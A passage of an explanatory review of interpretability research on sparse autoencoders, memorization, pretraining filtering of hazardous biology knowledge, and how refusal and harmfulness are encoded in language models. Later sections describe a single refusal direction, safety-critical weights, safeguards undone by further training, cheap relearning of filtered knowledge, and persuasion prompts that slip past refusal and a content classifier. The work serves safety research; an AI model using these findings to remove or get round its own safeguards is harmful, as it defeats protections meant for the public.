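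More training on the difficult cases made the writer worse overall. After De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained it on passages that activated the latents it had failed on, it could activate 26 new latents in the larger sample but could no longer activate 304 others. When they trained it on groups of similar failures instead, its failure rate rose slightly even on the latents used in training, from 88% to 91%. These results are consistent with the information being missing from the input, although a better training method might have done less damage.

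The link between rarity and failure also depends partly on how failure is defined. Under a more lenient test, a latent failed only if it responded no more strongly to the texts written for it than to texts written for other latents. On this test 8.7% failed, and rarity hardly predicted which ones. So for many of the rare latents, the writer's texts were partly right, but not enough to make the latents fire.

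De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that any method that reads a single direction will struggle with the same latents, including the describers that produce plain English. They haven't tested this. If it is true, the method would be fairly reliable for a latent about biological weapons, which is a topic, and unreliable for one that detects a particular number or layout. (The same weakness with numbers shows up when a backdoor's trigger is a numerical code.)

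When the writer fails, it tends to produce coherent text about a related subject, which could easily mislead a reader. Running the text through the original model would show that it doesn't activate the latent. But even a text that does activate the latent may reflect only part of what activates it. Descriptions based on the writer's texts correctly identified only 38% of other passages on which a latent fired, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from a corpus.

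### What the reconstruction leaves out

All these methods start from latents in a dictionary or from supplied directions. A concept that has neither might still leave a trace in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. In Claude 3 Sonnet, all three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They call the error "dark matter", the name Olah had used for very rare features. The two needn't be the same, because error can have causes other than rare features, and combinations of common latents can reconstruct some rare concepts well.

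Engels and colleagues first asked how much of the error a linear function of the activation could predict. Missing features are one reason to expect that it could predict some of it. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for the direction (1, 0) but none for (0, 1). If the activation is (3, 2), the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2). A linear function that sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second predicts the error exactly for this and every other activation.

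Linear functions of the activation typically explained about half of the variance in an SAE's error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. They predicted the size of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length in most layers. Larger SAEs had smaller errors, but the tokens they reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did.

In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear function predicted, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents per token stayed the same. Since larger dictionaries learn more features and only the linear part of the error shrank, the researchers infer that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part.

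They tested this by training a separate SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the predicted direction but small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part affects what the model does and researchers can't dismiss it as noise.

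The nonlinear part of the error was also hard to remove. A better procedure for choosing which latents to activate cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier components of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part. If this part stays constant at larger scales, wider dictionaries of this type can achieve only limited improvement.

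Later work has investigated several possible causes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same linear test to SAEs trained on a single domain, on the hypothesis that much of the error consists of linear features the SAE hasn't learned. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason other than rarity for missing features. In its idealised setting, the SAE represents a feature too weakly if the feature shares its dimensions with many others, and with enough overlap the feature can vanish. If this happens in real models, a common concept could be missing too, and collecting more examples of it wouldn't necessarily help.

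The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied isn't the main cause either. With 64 active latents, their SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Handling the direction separately helped in Qwen-2.5-7B but reduced this error by less than 5% in the other models.

The size of an SAE's error doesn't show how many concepts are missing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that researchers have used "dark matter" for several quantities that aren't interchangeable. These include the share of variance that an SAE fails to explain and the share of a model's traced computation that passes through the error instead of through latents, neither of which is a count of missing features.

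A missing rare feature would also barely change the average reconstruction error, just as it barely changes an SAE's training loss. The linear prediction could miss such a feature too, because researchers fit it by minimising an average error, which would barely rise if the feature were left out.

Reconstruction error would be more informative on selected examples. Researchers could collect passages about a known hazard and similar harmless passages, then train a probe to distinguish the two sets using their reconstruction errors. If the probe worked on new passages, the dictionary must have left out some information about the hazard. For hazards nobody has specified, a large error on a token could at best be a reason to look more closely. As Muhamed and colleagues point out, the error doesn't distinguish one kind of rare feature from another.

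## Memorized text and hazardous knowledge

Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs for which its largest dictionary had no latent, so models can evidently store facts that dictionaries miss. Researchers who study memorization can look for such facts without a dictionary, by changing the training data or editing the model's weights. Their results are relevant to hazardous knowledge because a model probably stores a dangerous detail from a few technical papers in much the same way as any other rarely mentioned fact.

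### When one example is worth memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition for models that assign labels to inputs. The memorization score of example $i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with}}(i) - P_{\text{without}}(i)$$

Here $P_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the probability that a model labels the example correctly after training on the whole training set, and $P_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the same probability after training on everything except that example. If 95% of models trained with a photo of an unusual bird label it correctly, but only 15% of models trained without it do, the photo's score is 0.8. An ordinary photo of a pigeon scores close to zero, because models get it right either way. (The score is the example's influence on itself, but defined by actual retraining and not by the derivative in an influence function.)

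Feldman argues that accuracy can require memorizing labels when the data have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a large share. In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of many small groups, such as bird species photographed from particular angles, and a learner can't reliably label a group's members until it has trained on one of them. In a training set of $n$ examples, many groups with a frequency of about $1/n$ appear exactly once.

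Memorizing that one example helps with the rest of the group, which makes up about $1/n$ of future inputs. But a lone example could also come from a group so rare that the learner will never meet it again. The learner can't tell which kind it has, so the best policy is to memorize both. Feldman proves that each lone example a learner fails to fit costs it, on average, at least

$$\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

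in accuracy, where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. This is the average frequency of a group, given that exactly one example of it turned up. If half of the lone examples come from groups with frequency $1/n$ and half from groups a hundred times rarer, $\tau$ is about $0.5/n$.

Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and $\tau$ is about $0.47/n$. A learner that doesn't fit those single examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

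Measuring memorization by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data, so every example was missing from about 30% of the runs. This was enough to estimate all the memorization scores at once. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, 32% of the training examples scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

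The same runs also gave estimates of how much each training image helped with each test image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points:

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 888 (8.9% of the test set) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
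| Test images with only one such training image | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retraining lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 points, and nearly all of that came from the affected images. The pairs with the highest influence were almost always near-duplicate photos, an accident of how people collected the data, but more than 80% of the pairs had influence below that level.

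Most of the memorization was in the networks' internal representation, which interpretability tools examine, rather than in the final layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept the representation from a fully trained network and retrained only the final layer, 38 training images had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks.

These are image classifiers, and language models don't have labels in the same sense. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and it measured memorization with influence functions. For a language model, the natural counterpart of a lone photo is a fact that appears in a single document.

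### Do models learn skills in order of use?

A related theory covers skills as well as facts. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's abilities come in discrete pieces, which they call quanta, and that the model has either learned a piece or not. Some pieces help on far more inputs than others. They assume that the $k$-th most useful piece helps on a share of inputs proportional to

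$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is now a constant that sets how quickly usefulness falls off. If each piece saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies, the best order in which to learn them is from most to least used. The loss still to be gained after learning $n$ pieces is then proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. This would explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly with scale even if it acquires each skill abruptly.

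The theory also predicts how far into the tail a model gets. If a model needs $m$ examples to learn a piece, a training set of size $D$ teaches it every piece for which $D\,p_k \ge m$, so

$$n \propto (D/m)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about five times as many pieces. The next model could therefore learn a hazardous fact that was too rare for the previous one to learn.

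Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. Some tasks came up much more often than others. Small networks learned each task suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models was tentative. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting a typical token takes several skills.

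Later work has mostly questioned the idea that frequency alone sets the order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, where a task's training signal is proportional to how often it appears. The networks in the 500-task experiment used another optimiser, Adam, and still learned roughly in order of frequency, so this objection is more about timing than order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent when many build on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) summarises recent evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

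So a model might need few examples of a rarely used skill if it has already learned everything the skill builds on. This doesn't apply to isolated facts, such as who runs a particular company, which a model can't infer from general knowledge of a subject like chemistry.

### Sharp for one text, flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorized text in the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training data are public. Earlier studies had found that memorized examples tend to have high curvature, meaning that a small change to the weights in the wrong direction sharply increases the loss on that example. One might therefore expect memorized text to lie in the highest-curvature directions of the whole model.

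A direction that stores a memorized text has higher curvature than a widely used direction on that text, but lower curvature when averaged over many texts. Suppose a model has trained on a million texts and memorized some of them. Each memorized text has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 on that text and 0 on every other text, while a direction that helps with grammar has a curvature of 1 on every text. The grammar direction's average curvature is 1, and each memorized direction's is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001.

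To find these directions in a real model, Merullo and colleagues used the K-FAC approximation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two small matrices, which have two million entries between them:

$$H_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}]$$

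Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the layer's input and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies the whole of $A$. $A$ has main directions $\mathbf{v}_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and $G$ has main directions $\mathbf{u}_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. Pairing these directions splits the layer's weight matrix into components, one for each pair, and each component has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i \mu_j$. A component has high curvature if the layer often receives strong input along $\mathbf{v}_j$ and the loss is sensitive to the layer's output along $\mathbf{u}_i$.

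Because K-FAC treats inputs and gradients as independent, this estimate probably makes rarely used components look flatter than they are. Suppose a component's input and gradient are both nonzero only on the same share $p$ of tokens. Its true average curvature is proportional to $p$, but the K-FAC estimate is proportional to $p^2$. For a component used on one token in a thousand, the estimate is a thousand times too small. The ranking therefore partly reflects how rarely components are used, though this may help to isolate memorized text.

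The components' activity differed between memorized and ordinary text, though with a lot of overlap. At the input to layer 22, the flattest half of the directions were 23% more active on memorized passages than on ordinary text, while the sharpest tenth were 26% more active on ordinary text.

### What the model loses with its flat directions

Merullo and colleagues then deleted the flat components by setting them to zero. They kept components in order of curvature, highest first, until these made up 60% of the total curvature. This can remove most of a matrix. For example, if the gradient strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 3 and 1, multiplying them gives four components with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so the edit deletes the other three.

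They applied the edit to two of the three feed-forward weight matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer model. The edit needs no list of memorized passages, although they used such passages to choose the layers. To measure recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a passage it had memorized and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. For historical quotations, they checked the last eight tokens.

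| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| The same trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
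| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The edited model nearly stopped reciting memorized text and lost much of its factual recall and arithmetic ability, but it reasoned about as well as before. On one maths problem it wrote out the same steps as the original model, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Across 27 hard reasoning tasks, the average score fell from 49.9% to 47.5%, and two tasks that required arithmetic and counting account for more than half of that drop.

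Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Accuracy in naming the person who runs a given company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy in naming the largest city in a given country hardly changed. The frequency ranking is rough because it comes from an earlier model trained on different data.

Arithmetic shows that a skill can depend on low-curvature directions without being rare in the data, since sums are common in text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums or may calculate them with precise, narrow directions, but their results don't show which.

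The benchmarks only partly show the damage the edit does. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit, which removes the smallest components of the weight matrices without using curvature, did about as well on the 7B model, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. It did worse on the quotations in a smaller model, leaving 39.6% compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit. The results are therefore good evidence that recitation depends on minor components of the weights, but weaker evidence that curvature is the best way to find them.

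Merullo and colleagues did not train a sparse autoencoder, so their experiment provides no evidence on whether the latents active during recitation or factual recall are stable. They also do not claim to have erased the memories permanently, and expect that further training could bring them back.

### Filtering hazardous text before training

If hazardous knowledge comes from a small number of documents, a model that never sees those documents should lack it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

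Those shares greatly overstate how much of the text was hazardous, because O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the final stage, a trained classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

To measure what the models had lost, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. The standard version is a poor test, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a version in which the model judges each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

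O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models either, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models. This fits the view that safeguards added after training mostly hide knowledge that is still in the weights.

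The protection is modest in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing it would take less than $100 of computing if a suitable dataset already existed. O'Brien and colleagues think the dataset is the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that missing information made the filtered models slow to relearn.

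Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. One reason to filter tokens is that models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Document filtering had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Relearning medicine took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

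Even in specialised text, the useful tokens may be few. *Bergson* (2026) describes an experiment that retrained a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model mostly on the missing biology and ranked the tokens by their influence on the model's test performance. Leaving out the top 10% raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

Filtering removed less knowledge from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models still got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew, but improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. They evidently learned something about viruses from the rest of the data. Filtering did almost no harm to performance on non-viral proteins. Further training on the removed proteins restored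 the lost ability and cost at most about $80 in computing.

Developers can also influence where a model stores such knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines a chosen subject to designated parameters, which can be deleted afterwards. For the same loss of unwanted abilities, the method kept more of the wanted ones than filtering did. *DETER* (2026) aims instead to suppress learning of a subject during the original training, so that teaching it to the model later takes more work. The paper also cautions, based on earlier research, that stronger attacks can show such protections to be much less durable than they first appeared.

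### Facts and the reasoning that uses them

The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the relevant paper, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Merullo and colleagues found a similar pattern after deleting flat components from a model. It kept 93% to 99% of its accuracy when it had a source text, and 74% to 86% when it had to recall facts.

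One of these experiments changed the data and the other changed the weights, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that recalled facts and the reasoning that uses them depend on different parts of a model. The results place rarely mentioned facts in the tail in two senses, since these facts are rare in the data and associated with low curvature. Reading comprehension and logical reasoning are not in the tail in either sense.

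Merullo and colleagues didn't test hazardous knowledge, so any conclusion about dangerous capability is an inference. Their closest results are from a general exam, on which the edit lowered the biology score from 47.8% to 45.3%, health from 34.5% to 30.1% and chemistry from 16.3% to 12.0%. The chemistry score was already low before the edit, on questions with up to ten options. The recited passages are also a poor proxy for hazardous knowledge, because many are web boilerplate, scripture or poetry that always appears in the same words, whereas technical facts appear in varied wording. A question about a company's chief executive is a closer comparison.

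A model can also know the facts without being able to do harm with them. O'Brien and colleagues stress that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge and that a real capability may need much more, such as using tools over many steps. Those skills are common in ordinary work, so there is little reason to expect them in the tail. However, facts and skills aren't entirely separate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them, so a model with several rare facts might do more than repeat them one at a time.

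Filtering training data seems to work less well for dispositions than for facts. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which a model can show without such knowledge. This explanation fits Rosser and Lee's finding that a model kept using bold text after they had deleted every bold marker from its fine-tuning data.

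An auditor can test for hazardous knowledge without a latent for it by asking the model questions, as all the tests of filtered language models did. But the auditor has to know what to ask, and a model with safeguards added after training may fail the test while still holding the knowledge. The threshold that Templeton and colleagues found suggests that a dictionary will often have no latent for a fact that nobody has thought to ask about.

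Broad subjects are much easier to detect than single facts. To label medical tokens for their filter, Rathi and Radford took an existing dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B and found 600 that responded to medical content. But probes on their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, even though the filtered models had learned very little medicine. They were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A latent or probe could therefore detect dangerous biology well in a model that has learned almost none, so detection is weak evidence of hazardous knowledge.

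## Refusal and the detection of harmful requests

Single facts are hard to find inside a model partly because so few documents contain them. By contrast, developers train chat models on many examples of declining harmful requests, so researchers can easily collect and label thousands of refusals. Studying refusal therefore shows how well the tools work on a safety behaviour when rarity isn't an obstacle.

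### One direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on $n$ = 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{harmful}} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

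This is called the difference in means. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so $\mathbf{r}$ is (4, 0). The second coordinate varies between prompts, but its average is the same in both groups, so it cancels.

Arditi and colleagues calculated this difference at every layer and at several token positions just after the instruction, then kept the candidate that affected refusal most cleanly. A single direction controlled refusal in each of the 13 models. The models refused harmful requests only when it was present, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests too, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. Researchers use the same subtraction to find directions for other broad traits, including the persona directions linked to broad misalignment.

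The calculation has no random starting point, so it always gives the same direction for the same prompts, but the choice of prompts could change the result. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They compared directions calculated from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts with one calculated from almost 20,000 prompts. Over 100 random draws, the average cosine similarity was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.90.

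A simple model of the noise explains why so few prompts are enough. Let $\Delta$ be the length of the true difference, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the activations within each group, summed over all dimensions. The error in $\mathbf{r}$ has an average squared length of $2\sigma^2/n$. If it is spread over many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the true direction, so

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2\sigma^2/(n\Delta^2)}}$$

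A cosine of 0.96 at $n = 32$ implies that $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ is about 1.4. The formula then gives cosines of about 0.99 for 128 examples of each kind, 0.86 for eight, 0.72 for three and 0.52 for one. So three labelled examples of each kind might recover the refusal direction closely enough to match under the 0.7 rule for dictionary latents. But a behaviour that shifts the activations a tenth as far would need 100 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

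The refusal direction also depends on the kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, and questions that treat the model as a person. Within a category, directions from different samples had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Between categories, it was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, the model stressed that it isn't human.

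Even for harmful requests alone, there may be no unique direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for cones, which consist of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + \lambda_k\mathbf{b}_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $k$ directions at right angles to each other. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions all controlled refusal.

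Two directions drawn uniformly at random from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of about 0.70, and nearly half of such pairs would fail the 0.7 rule even though either direction would control refusal. Two searches could therefore find different directions for a behaviour that is neither rare nor weak, just as two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different directions.

Joad and colleagues also looked for refusal in existing dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. For each of 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 latents whose firing rates differed most between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in every list. They call these latents a core, and describe a longer tail of latents for particular topics or styles of refusal.

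The latents in this "core" recur across categories within one dictionary, which is not evidence about whether they would recur in a retrained one. The overlap may also be somewhat inflated, because 10 of the 11 categories were compared with the same pool of harmless prompts.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A difference between harmful and harmless prompts could reflect the model's assessment of the request or its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by examining harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

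At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn, they were closer to those for other accepted instructions. The model seems to represent harmfulness mainly at the first of these tokens and refusal mainly at the second.

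Zhao and colleagues tested whether the refusal and harmfulness directions have different effects by adding a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Strengthening a direction that only encourages refusal should leave the answer at "No". Strengthening the refusal direction generally had this result, while strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly".

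The harmfulness direction is useful for detection because it can reveal harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion to avoid refusal. With the open model Qwen2, the detector classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely, so that a model is more likely to refuse requests it represents as harmful.

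The separation may be less clean than this suggests. Joad and colleagues also calculated a direction by comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. Its cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction was only about 0.1, although both directions come from comparing refusals with answers. They conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. However, they calculated that direction just before the model's reply, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal.

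The direction for mistaken refusals was also less reproducible. Estimates from separate samples had an average cosine of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for refusals of harmful requests. Researchers have far fewer mistaken refusals to work with, which could explain the lower figure, but so could a smaller difference between the two groups.

### Safety in a small share of the weights

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the model's weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models by their importance for declining harmful requests and, separately, for ordinary tasks. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Refusal depended heavily on these weights, about 3% of the total, while performance on ordinary tasks depended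 on them only slightly.

They also divided each weight matrix into ranks, components that each write to a single output direction, and found that about 2.5% of the ranks were critical for safety. Both shares depend on cut-offs that they chose by trying many combinations. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies that put the share of safety-critical neurons at 1% to 5%.

The number of weights a behaviour depends on doesn't determine how often the behaviour occurs, how much variance it accounts for or whether researchers will find the same component again. The figure of "3% of the weights" therefore doesn't show that safety is in the tail. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is about 200 million, and the model may use them on every harmful request. Similarly, the refusal direction is one direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, yet small samples of prompts recover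 it with a cosine of 0.96.

Whether researchers find the same weights again is a separate question, which Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, investigated. They argue that a real safety region should be the same whichever harmful prompts researchers use to find it. They applied published methods to ten sets of harmful prompts and measured the overlap of the resulting regions $S_1, \dots, S_{10}$ as intersection over union:

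$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}$$

For the methods that select individual weights or neurons, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after the researchers excluded components that were also important for ordinary tasks. A method based on small added weight matrices gave an overlap of 0.01 on one model, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the results of a method for finding whole layers. They conclude that current techniques don't reliably identify a stable safety region.

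These overlaps look worse than they are, because a weight counts as shared only if it is in all ten sets. Suppose each set contains 100 weights, with 80 in all ten sets and 20 in no other set. The intersection has 80 weights and the union has 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, so the overlap is 0.29, even though 80% of every set is shared. An overlap of 0.29 can also occur when only about 31% of each set is shared by all ten, if most of the other weights appear in several sets. If each set were a random 1% of the weights, the overlap would be almost zero.

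Overlap looks much higher when only two sets are compared. *NeST* (2026) reports that the safety neurons found with two different collections of harmful prompts overlapped by more than 90% in most models. The overlap was lower when the researchers kept the same prompts but retrained the probes with a different random seed. They attribute this mainly to neurons near the cut-off and redundant neurons. By the same measure, two of the ten sets in the example would overlap by 80/120, or 67%. The number of sets therefore explains part of the disagreement with Li, Su and colleagues, and differences in method probably explain some of the rest.

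Another objection is that the weights that matter for safety may not be specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which a model's weights move during helpful and harmful training. The two sets of directions overlapped strongly, and the researchers found no separate subspace for safety. They describe the shared directions as a general-purpose learning subspace. So the evidence that refusal has a reproducible location is stronger for activations than for weights.

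### Probes and dictionaries on harmful intent

Harmful requests are also a good test of whether detecting a behaviour requires a dictionary with a latent for it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled prompts as harmful based on what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused.

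They trained their classifiers on 4,046 examples, with harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and harmless ones from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources. These included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

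They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on held-out data of the same kind and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single latent did much worse, failing to fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe, although the best single latent then came close in some cases.

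Smith and colleagues also found that some of the relevant information was missing from the dictionary altogether. When they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar held-out prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The probe on the original activations misranked about one in 1,000 pairs of unfamiliar prompts, while the probe on the reconstructions misranked about one in 20. After the further training on chat data, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

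Existing dictionaries contain latents related to refusal. Joad and colleagues rebuilt the refusal directions from these latents, and the average cosine with the original directions ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 across categories. But a cosine of 0.92 leaves 15% of a direction's squared length unaccounted for. This could partly explain why the dictionary does well on familiar prompts but less well on disguised ones, although no one has tested this.

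Smith and colleagues had expected a few meaningful latents to generalise better than a probe that uses the whole activation. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may represent the relevant concepts poorly or lack some of them. The results were one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority.
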